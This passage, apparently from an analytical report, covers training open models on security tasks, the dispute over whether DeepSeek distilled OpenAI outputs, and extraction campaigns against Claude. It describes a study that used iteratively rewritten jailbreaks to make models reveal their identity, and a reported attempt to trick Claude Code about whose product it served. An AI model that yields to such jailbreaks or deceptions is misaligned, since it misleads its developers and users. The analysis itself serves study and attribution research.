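Lbath and colleagues also separated better working habits from better repairs. Let $c$ be the share of tasks on which a model tests its code after editing it, $q_v$ its success rate on those tasks and $q_u$ its success rate on the rest. The overall score is then

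$$S = c\,q_v + (1 - c)\,q_u$$

The 12B model rarely checked its work at first. Training raised $c$ from 20.7% to 82.7% and left $q_v$ flat, so the model's repairs were no better when it did check them. For the 31B student of GPT-5.4-mini, $c$ rose from 92.7% to 100% and $q_v$ from 62.6% to 72.7%. More frequent checking alone would have raised its score from 58.0% to about 62.6%, and the other two-thirds of the gain came from better repairs.

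These are defensive tasks, and distillation may work differently for finding or exploiting flaws. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) shows how a teacher's reasoning about finding flaws becomes training data. Claude Opus 4.7 examined pairs of vulnerable and safe functions by querying a map of how the code's parts connect. Before it could report a flaw, it had to make at least one query that might prove it wrong. The researchers gave it a partial hint about the right answer, because otherwise most of the money would have gone on failed investigations. They then filtered out poor reports, removed the hints and fine-tuned the student on the rest to prepare it for reinforcement learning. The student learned which tools to use, in what order, and what evidence to cite. All of this appears in the teacher's visible output, so hiding the teacher's internal reasoning trace would not have stopped the student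 from learning it.

This kind of training doesn't require a closed teacher. *Antares* (2026) describes models for locating vulnerabilities that learned security reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before reinforcement learning. The developers used a single teacher to keep the style of reasoning consistent, whereas Zhuo and colleagues had found that several teachers worked better because together they solved a wider range of challenges.

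Hints let a teacher model solve more tasks, but *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) suggests that guided solutions can be worse training examples. The project trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to gain administrator rights on a Linux test system and compared training sets of 2,000 examples. Examples from teachers that had worked without guidance seemed to help more, because they included exploration and recovery from mistakes.

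### Which security tasks a program can score

Reinforcement learning requires many scored attempts, so the scoring has to be fast, consistent and hard to cheat. Checking a captured flag is fast and consistent because a program only has to compare two strings. It is hard to cheat only if the model can't look up the answer, which is why OpenAI blocked so many websites. Some of CTF-Dojo's systems generate a new flag each time they start, so a flag from an earlier run won't work.

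Reproducing a known bug also suits automatic scoring. The model receives a program and a description of a bug, and must produce an input that triggers the bug. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that Google's OSS-Fuzz project supplies tens of thousands of confirmed examples, far more than any other security task offers. The scoring program must check that a crash comes from the described bug, because complex programs can fail in dozens of ways and causing just any crash is fairly easy.

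CyberGym, a widely used test of this skill with 1,507 vulnerabilities, accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired version. If the official repair was incomplete, the test rejects a correct input because it crashes both versions. Unrelated changes between the versions can also affect the result. Xiaomi instead compares the type of error in the crash report, and the function where it occurred, with those of the known bug. It decided against using language models as judges because they gave different verdicts on the same input.

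Deciding whether code is vulnerable is harder to reward. A model that guesses between "vulnerable" and "safe" is right about half the time, so rewarding the verdict alone also reinforces bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. *From SFT to RL* (2026) makes this point about pass-or-fail rewards, and adds that plain fine-tuning doesn't teach a model to recognise wrong answers because it shows only correct ones. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) found that fine-tuned models did well when the safe examples were unrelated code, but struggled to learn the difference between vulnerable code and its repaired version. The models had probably learned what vulnerable programs tend to look like rather than what makes them vulnerable.

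There is also no automatic check for how serious a flaw is, because that depends on who uses the software and what it protects. Some of the work analysts do has standard answers. *Minerva* (2026) trains models to assign attack techniques and types of weakness to standard categories. A program can compare the models' answers with the correct labels and give partial credit for near misses.

The success of a long intrusion can be checked, for example by whether the model stole a file on a test network, but models seldom get that far. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time. It completes the whole attack in $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4%, of attempts, and a group of 16 attempts has a 43% chance of including a success. At 80% per step, those figures fall to 0.08% and 1.3%. Real steps aren't independent and a model can often retry, but the calculation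 shows how a modest weakness at each step can leave reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reward.

Each attempt also takes a lot of compute. Xiaomi's training attempts average roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, while AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for one run on a cyber range. Developers can instead reward partial progress, as *Mastermind* (2026) does with milestones in CyberGym, but someone has to define the milestones for each new kind of attack.

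### Strong coders, weaker exploit writers

Xiaomi's results let readers compare coding and security skill in models much stronger than Qwen3-32B. Security tasks made up 4% of the tasks in its main round of reinforcement learning, or about 1,000 attempts per training step, and all of them involved reproducing bugs. In the table, DeepSWE is a test of long programming tasks, not the Together AI model of the same name. ExploitGym, like ExploitBench, tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit.

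| Model | DeepSWE (coding) | CyberGym (reproducing bugs) | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 19.0% | 40.0% | 0.2% | 16.6% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 67.9% | 95.1% | 6.0% | 25.3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 71.9% | 94.0% | 17.8% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | not reported | 22.1% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | not reported | 30.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0% | not reported | 28.4% | 78.0% |

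(The CyberGym scores come from Xiaomi's corrected version of the test.)

Across all six models, DeepSWE and ExploitBench scores correlate at about 0.7, but among the four strongest coders the correlation is about zero. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern makes sense because a model that codes badly can't write exploits, while among good coders, exploit-writing ability depends on something other than coding skill. MiMo-V2.6-Pro codes slightly better than Claude Fable 5 but scores 30 points lower on ExploitBench.

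Xiaomi calls bug reproduction a foundation for exploit development, and its scores suggest that models must learn much more beyond it. Its Flash model reproduces bugs as well as its Pro model but is about half as good on ExploitBench. CyberGym scores rose sharply from the previous version, but coding scores rose just as sharply, so the gain is hard to attribute to security training.

Some of the remaining gap may not be specific to security. MiMo-V2.6-Pro matched the closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an older set of command-line tasks, but scored 34.9% on the harder version 4.0, compared with 39.9% to 49.0% for the closed models. The same general weakness on difficult, many-stage work may affect exploit development.

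The exercises in Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo would hardly reveal such a weakness, because each has a known solution and models had at most 40 turns to find it. ExploitBench tests skills closer to those an attacker needs, and it measures progress through several stages of an exploit. A developer could use these scores as rewards to train a model on exploits without a closed model as teacher, provided the model being trained reached the first stages often enough to learn from them.

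## The dispute over whether DeepSeek trained on OpenAI outputs

Zhuo and colleagues could identify which models generated their training text. DeepSeek has not published this information for V3 or R1, and since January 2025 OpenAI and US officials have accused the company of training on text from closed models. The accusation matters for the cyber lag because R1-Zero is the best evidence that an open developer can train a model to reason without using a closed model's outputs. If text from OpenAI's models contributed to R1-Zero's reasoning ability, that evidence is weaker than it looks.

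### The 2025 inquiry and DeepSeek's reply

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models". In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China said it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1. Mahmood (2026) quotes that finding in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the same committee on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

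In its first paper on R1, DeepSeek said it had tried several ways of producing the few thousand examples for R1's warm start. One was "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers", but DeepSeek did not say whose models, which left room for suspicion. Mahmood infers that DeepSeek's researchers probably used a few accounts with a closed developer to create these examples.

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version in Nature, says more specifically that R1-Zero wrote the solutions and DeepSeek's own V3 tidied them. An unnamed "LLM" rewrote some examples in a more conversational style. This may also have been V3, but the supplement doesn't say. These examples cannot explain R1's skill at mathematics, because according to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's AIME score after the warm start was 59.0%, well below the 77.9% that R1-Zero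 had reached without it.

DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models, according to Scientific American. In the supplement to the Nature paper, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers". It also says it did not intentionally include OpenAI-generated text in the cooldown, the last phase of a base model's training, when developers often use their best data.

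That leaves an indirect route from OpenAI to R1, through the training data of V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek says that the mathematical and programming data contained a lot of reasoning, which helped V3-Base produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of that reasoning may have come from OpenAI's models, but nobody has measured how much this contributed to R1.

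In one experiment relevant to the dispute, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024. OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, a month later, so the base model couldn't have learned from o1's outputs. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 22.3% of the problems in AIME 2024 and 18.1% of those in AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. The experiment shows that long reasoning can develop without examples from o1, though the scores are far below R1's. The base model could still have learned from the ordinary answers of older models such as GPT-4, which were already common on the web.

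OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, which would also have made them difficult to copy. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure DeepSeek had not trained R1 on OpenAI examples. But he took the results of other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method as evidence that it probably works well enough without those examples. Huan Sun found DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

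### What the denial leaves out

The denial covers reasoning examples and the training of the base model, but not the roughly 200,000 general examples in R1's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek took some of these from V3's fine-tuning data, and the Nature supplement doesn't say who or what wrote the V3 data. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 attributes the general replies in that set to an earlier DeepSeek model, V2.5, with human annotators checking them. This leaves open who or what wrote V2.5's own fine-tuning data.

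Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which grades the company on disclosure, gives it no credit for explaining how it acquired its data. The report does credit DeepSeek for describing its synthetic data, but finds that it has not fully accounted for the data used between V3 and R1. The report also reproduces a general company statement that DeepSeek licenses data from third parties. This is hard to reconcile with a base model trained only on web pages and e-books, unless the licensed data went into other models or later stages of training. The critique behind *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* also objects to "opaque training data disclosure".

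### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American laboratories. In Reuters' report, carried by The News, OpenAI said it had observed "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees". Bloomberg reported that an internal review suggested these accounts had used third-party routers, which forward requests and can hide who sent them. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models in "programmatic ways".

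These are claims about access and collection. Bloomberg says the purpose was to train the next generation of R1, so the memo's new evidence mainly concerns later models. Politicians and commentators soon made stronger claims. John Moolenaar, the committee's chair, said Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says the routers let DeepSeek's models train on ChatGPT.

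Account logs can show that someone at DeepSeek received certain text from OpenAI's models, but not that the text entered a training set or that DeepSeek used that set for a model it released. Employees of an AI company might also query a rival's model to compare it with their own or to get help with programming. Hiding the source of the requests doesn't prove distillation either, because OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China and anyone there has to get around the restriction to use them for any purpose. The number of replies would help distinguish distillation from these other uses, since comparing two models takes perhaps a few thousand replies, while a large fine-tuning set can contain a million.

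Mahmood reports that, according to the memo, distillers now also use OpenAI's models to filter data and imitate human feedback. A developer who does this may not train on any text from OpenAI's models, in which case a search of the training data for copied replies would find nothing, even though those models were used.

Chinese models have trailed American models by about seven months on average, and Mahmood also argues that independent work would be very unlikely to produce such a consistent gap. But a constant ratio between the two sides' effective compute would produce one too. If effective compute grows tenfold each year on both sides and one side always has a quarter as much, that side stays log 4 / log 10 = 0.60 years behind, or about seven months, without copying anything.

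### Can a model's answers identify its teacher?

The models' outputs might show what DeepSeek trained on, even if the logs can't. V3's outputs sometimes identify it as ChatGPT, which Mahmood sees as a sign of very large-scale distillation. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to turn such observations into a measurement in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. The team included researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Peking University.

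The identity test started with 50 questions, such as "Which team or company developed you?", embedded in jailbreaks, which are text designed to make a model ignore its usual instructions. A program repeatedly rewrote the jailbreaks and kept the versions that worked. GPT-4o-mini checked the replies against facts about each model. The strict score is the share of attempts in which a model's reply identified it as another known model.

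| Model | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | not reported | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | not reported | 29% |

Meta's largest base model in the table scored about as high as R1. Lee and colleagues interpret base models' high scores as a sign of more distillation, but also note that developers train these models mostly on public web data, which contains other models' outputs. Web text may therefore be enough to make a model misidentify itself this often under pressure.

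The more suspicious result is that DeepSeek's models still scored high after fine-tuning, while Llama's and Qwen's scores fell sharply. DeepSeek may have fine-tuned on text in which a model called itself ChatGPT, or may have done less to teach its models their own names. The jailbreak prompts also supplied identity-related terms that the models could repeat. When the team counted only cases where the reply contained such terms and the prompt did not, V3's score fell to 7% and R1's to 5%.

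The test can also miss distillation. Microsoft's Phi-4, which the study describes as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, usually named Microsoft as its developer, sometimes together with OpenAI. A developer can hide such evidence by adding a few training examples with the right name.

The team's similarity test used questions from three public collections. A language model compared each reply with GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, and scored the similarity from 1 to 5. V3 averaged 4.10, against 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B. The result depends on the measure and the subject, though. V3 ranked only seventh of the eleven models compared with GPT-4o by the share of word pairs in common. On mathematics, V3 scored 4.13, barely above Claude's 4.11 and below the 4.31 of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the study counts Claude and Gemini among the least distilled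 models.

To validate the method, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data. Its replies became more similar with each pass, so distillation can raise the similarity score. But two models can also give similar answers because both are correct, or because their developers prefer the same layout.

The study's results for reasoning models show that this problem is serious. On mathematics problems, R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview, higher than the 4.50 of OpenAI's later o1. R1's six students, which DeepSeek openly trained on R1's data, scored only 3.24 to 3.78 for similarity to R1. If the score measured distillation, it would be stronger evidence that R1 was trained on o1-preview than that the six students were trained on R1. The comparison uses different reference models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 0.9 points.

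The paper has nevertheless become evidence in the political dispute. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites it as a demonstration by Chinese researchers that Chinese models were distilled from Western ones. Lee and colleagues are more careful, warning that some of their jailbreaks may cause the inconsistencies they measure.

Cheung also reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the government has found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words, and traces of it can carry over to a student. It would be better evidence than a similar style, because no other developer would produce the same pattern by chance. But watermarked text can also reach a student through the web, so the strength of the pattern and the test used to find it would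 matter. As Cheung reports it, Bessent gave neither detail and did not name DeepSeek.

### The dates in the September 2026 advisory

The US government made its most specific accusation in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies state as fact that DeepSeek has run an organised distillation campaign since at least late 2024 to create training data for its models, "including R1, released in early 2025". OpenAI's account evidence alone can't establish that DeepSeek used the outputs for training.

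The entry then lists twelve closed models from which DeepSeek allegedly distilled data and capabilities "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of these models did not exist when DeepSeek released the original R1 on 20 January 2025, but DeepSeek later released several more models under the R1 and V3 names.

| Closed model in the advisory | Release date | First V3 or R1 version released afterwards |
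|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3 (December 2024) |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 (24 March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
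| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the name of any OpenAI model. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is probably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. So only two or three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original R1.

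If "R1 and V3" means every version under those names, DeepSeek could have used most of the models on the list. The May 2025 update of R1 could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews. FDD mentions that some AI developers accused DeepSeek of copying Gemini shortly after that update, which fits the dates. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before the update, too late to have influenced it much, so a later V3 model is more likely to have used it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only about two weeks old when V3.1 appeared, so they too are more likely to have been used for a later V3 model.

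Claude Sonnet 4.5 still doesn't fit the agencies' dates. It came out at the end of September 2025, so nobody could have distilled it through Anthropic's public service by mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used it to train V3.2, but only if the campaign continued into the autumn. Either the agencies' end date is too early or their list includes models from outside the period. Although the errors don't show that the campaign was invented, they suggest that the agencies combined evidence about different DeepSeek models, which makes the entry a poor guide to how the company trained the original R1.

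The list of skills that DeepSeek allegedly extracted includes legal work, creative and occupational writing, question answering, coaching and agentic functions, but not mathematics or competitive programming, the two areas where R1 improved most on V3. The listed skills fit the general part of R1's fine-tuning data much better than the reasoning part. General examples made up 22% of that dataset, and DeepSeek has explained their origin least. The agencies and DeepSeek could therefore both be largely right. DeepSeek may have used closed models' text for writing and conversation while developing R1's mathematical reasoning by reinforcement learning.

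The entry doesn't mention offensive security either. "Agentic functions" could help a model use tools in an attack, but the agencies don't say which functions they mean or how much text DeepSeek collected. They also call DeepSeek's quoted $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure covers only the computing for V3's final training run, so it would leave out the cost of data from any source.

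### Records that could settle the dispute

DeepSeek acknowledges that text generated by OpenAI's models reached V3-Base through web data. It is plausible that DeepSeek also deliberately collected closed models' replies and fine-tuned some versions of V3 or R1 on them. The evidence of deliberate use is stronger for the later versions than for the original R1, and there is little public evidence that R1's reasoning came from copied OpenAI traces.

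The most direct evidence would be DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for each model version, with the source of every example. An independent auditor could search it for replies that OpenAI sent to the suspected accounts. DeepSeek would have to show the auditor its files, and OpenAI its logs, but neither would have to publish them.

OpenAI could learn something even without DeepSeek's cooperation, because the weights of V3 and R1 are public. Suppose it has a log of $n$ prompts $x_i$ and the replies $y_i$ that it sent to suspected accounts. For each prompt, it could generate a new reply $y_i'$ with the same version of its model and the same settings. It would then compare the probabilities that DeepSeek's model gives to the two replies:

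$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_\theta(y_i' \mid x_i) \right]$$

If DeepSeek's model never trained on the logged replies, it should treat them no differently from the new ones, and $D$ should be close to zero. This is true even if the model writes like ChatGPT, because both replies come from ChatGPT's own model. A value clearly above zero across thousands of prompts would indicate that the logged replies, or close copies, were in the training data. An outsider should run the test, since OpenAI has an interest in the result.

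A result near zero would not rule out that DeepSeek used OpenAI outputs. It could have rewritten the outputs before training on them, used them only to filter other data, or erased most traces with later reinforcement learning. Neither this test nor an audit could measure how much the outputs had improved the model. For that, DeepSeek would have to repeat the fine-tuning without them and compare the two models.

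## The extraction campaigns against Claude

The number of replies a company collects helps distinguish distillation from ordinary use. On 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

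| Developer | Exchanges | Skills sought | Evidence linking the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
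| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |

(Request metadata is the information that accompanies a request, such as its time and origin.)

Anthropic says it is highly confident in all three attributions. It compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times.

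The evidence about purpose is strongest for MiniMax, because Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That alone proves little, since programmers who use Claude daily for work also switch to better models. Repetition of similar prompts is stronger evidence. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

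Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic published no logs. It also had a political interest in the findings. In the same report it argues for export controls on chips, saying that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on skills extracted from American models.

The totals are also uncertain because Anthropic doesn't say whether it counted all the traffic from suspect accounts or only the requests that looked like distillation. Many of the requests came through proxy services that resell access to Claude. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. Those customers can include students, professors and hobbyists, according to Lawfare.

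### Three uses of Claude's outputs

The simplest way to use Claude's outputs is to fine-tune another model on them as example answers. For a coding agent, a good example is the whole sequence of commands, results and edits that leads to a working program. Anthropic can't easily hide Claude's commands, because the customer's own software has to run them.

A second use is to obtain written-out reasoning. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This reconstruction may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. If a model fixes a bug after two wrong guesses and a failed test, an explanation written afterwards may go straight to the fix. A student model could learn the method from that text but would learn less about how to recover from mistakes. Moonshot also tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning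 traces in a later phase of its campaign.

DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In reinforcement learning, such grades can replace the pass-or-fail result of a test suite. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and Claude gives attempt $i$ a mark $c_{ik}$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$R_i = \sum_k w_k \, c_{ik}$$

Suppose Claude scores a student model's four attempts at a legal question 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so under GRPO the attempts' advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. The student generates all the text it learns from, and Claude supplies only the scores. This method is most useful for skills that a program can't check.

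Even if DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges for grading, they would have covered only about 290 training steps like R1-Zero's, because each step needs 512 grades (16 attempts at each of 32 questions). R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek ran live reinforcement learning through such scattered access, and suspects it was experimenting with rubrics. DeepSeek could also have used the grades to filter training data or to train its own grading model.

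Anthropic adds that distillers may use a model to write tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning. This could save them some of the work of building training environments.

### How much training data the exchanges could provide

Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts Moonshot and MiniMax's combined 16.4 million exchanges at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which Lambert helped build, had 20 billion tokens. Lambert thinks a set ten times that size would be reasonable, and that the two companies had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully.

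The amount of distinct text may be much smaller, because a coding agent's software usually resends the task's history with every API request. Suppose a task begins with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of 40 steps adds 1,000 tokens. The exchanges would average 25,500 tokens, close to Lambert's upper figure, and total about a million. But the complete record of the task, which is what a developer would train on, would contain only 45,000.

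If every exchange was one step of such a task, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected about 410,000 task records with 18 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's set. Anthropic doesn't define an exchange, so the true figure could be anywhere between this estimate and Lambert's. Even the low estimate is large for agent training. Together AI raised Qwen3-32B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 23.0% to 59.4% with only 258,000 attempts, not all of them successful.

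DeepSeek's exchanges come to only 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens on Lambert's assumptions. He calls their likely effect on DeepSeek's V4 negligible and suspects they were the work of a small team that much of the company didn't know about. The effect does seem likely to be negligible for a model as large as V4, especially as DeepSeek split the exchanges among three purposes. But 150,000 good examples can matter for a narrow skill. OpenThoughts greatly improved a small model with 31,600 examples.

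Token counts are a crude measure of how much distillation helps a student model. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, so a developer has to experiment to find out which outputs help.

### Coding skill and the cyber lag

Coding and agent work made up nearly all of the traffic, and Anthropic lists no campaign aimed at finding flaws, writing exploits or attacking networks. It does warn that governments might carry out offensive cyber operations with distilled models that lack safeguards.

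Any effect on the cyber lag was therefore probably indirect. Xiaomi's results suggest that better coding does little to improve exploit writing once a model codes well. General agent skills may matter more for long attacks. Poor use of time and tools held back gpt-oss in OpenAI's security tests, and GLM-5.2 may have stalled on The Last Ones because it lost track of a long plan. Records of Claude working through long software tasks contain examples of these skills, so training on those records might help an open model on cyber ranges even if none of the tasks involved security.

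### The allegation against Alibaba

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 1.7 times the total for the three earlier campaigns, but only about 26 exchanges per account per day. A programmer with a coding agent could easily make that many, so most of the accounts might have looked ordinary on their own.

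The campaign again targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic told the senators that distillation could help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner. But in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The others involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Alibaba's campaign could have been that one case, but its operators were probably copying models with weaker hacking skills than Mythos Preview.

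The September report raises the number of accused Chinese laboratories to seven. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) names Xiaomi among them, alongside Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

### The "critical core" claim

Two days before that report, on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader claim in their joint advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. The advisory's entries for Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai are short.

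| Developer | Period | Models allegedly used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | "Claude-4", Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus, Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine Claude and GPT-5 models | Coding and agent functions for its Step 4 model |
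| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies infer that distillation is the "critical core" from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the companies wanted the outputs, but not how much of their models' skill came from them. To judge that, the agencies would need to compare distillation with the companies' other work, such as initial training and reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines trained Inkling's base model on 45 trillion tokens, and even Lambert's upper estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax is less than 1% of that. Distillation could still be important, because a token of fine-tuning data usually contributes far more to a model's skill than a token of web text, but "billions of tokens" is not enough to establish that it is the core.

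The advisory also isn't fully independent of Anthropic's account. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), later parts of the advisory include MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and refer to companies' own disclosures about proxy networks. SecureWorld also notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns, and say only that it was "likely" aware of them.

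The agencies give some details that go beyond Anthropic's February report. They say that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts, and that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing it was a MiniMax product. If MiniMax trained on the resulting text, the trick could have kept its model from calling itself Claude. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development. That is ordinary use, even if it broke Anthropic's regional rules, and it may account for some of the 13 million exchanges.

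The Moonshot entry is the oddest. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts 18 American models in it, but several don't fit the accusation:

- OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b as an open-weight model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It provides its full chain of thought, as OpenAI explains in its model card, so Moonshot had no need to extract anything through an API.
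- GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is far too weak to teach a model of 2025 mathematics or software engineering. The agencies may have meant a different model.
- "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which the list also includes under its formal name. Its main purpose is to generate and edit images, while the skills in the entry are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, software engineering and mathematics.

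One possible explanation is that the agencies saw a list of models that Moonshot's software could call. Such a list would mix old, open and image models with those Moonshot used as teachers. It would show that Moonshot had access to the models, but not that it trained on each one's outputs. The most serious item on the list, Claude Fable 5's alleged role in training Kimi K3, needs separate evidence.

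MiniMax's entry has a problem with dates, as DeepSeek's does. Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, about three weeks after MiniMax released M2, so it could have helped only with later versions.

The claim about Z.ai matters most for the cyber lag. GPT-5.5 was one of the first two models to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and Z.ai's models have been among the strongest open ones at hacking. The agencies describe billions of tokens, and DeepSeek's entire fine-tuning set for R1's student models had 4.3 billion, so Z.ai could have built a full set of reasoning examples. The dates fit GLM-5.3, released by mid-September, better than GLM-5.2, released in June. If the claim is right, the first open model with Mythos-like exploit skills may have learned partly from a closed model of similar strength. But the stated purpose is general reasoning, and nobody has shown that the GPT-5.5 text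 contained security work.

### The replies

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba made no immediate comment on the June letter and, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), hadn't answered the state-run Global Times either. The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

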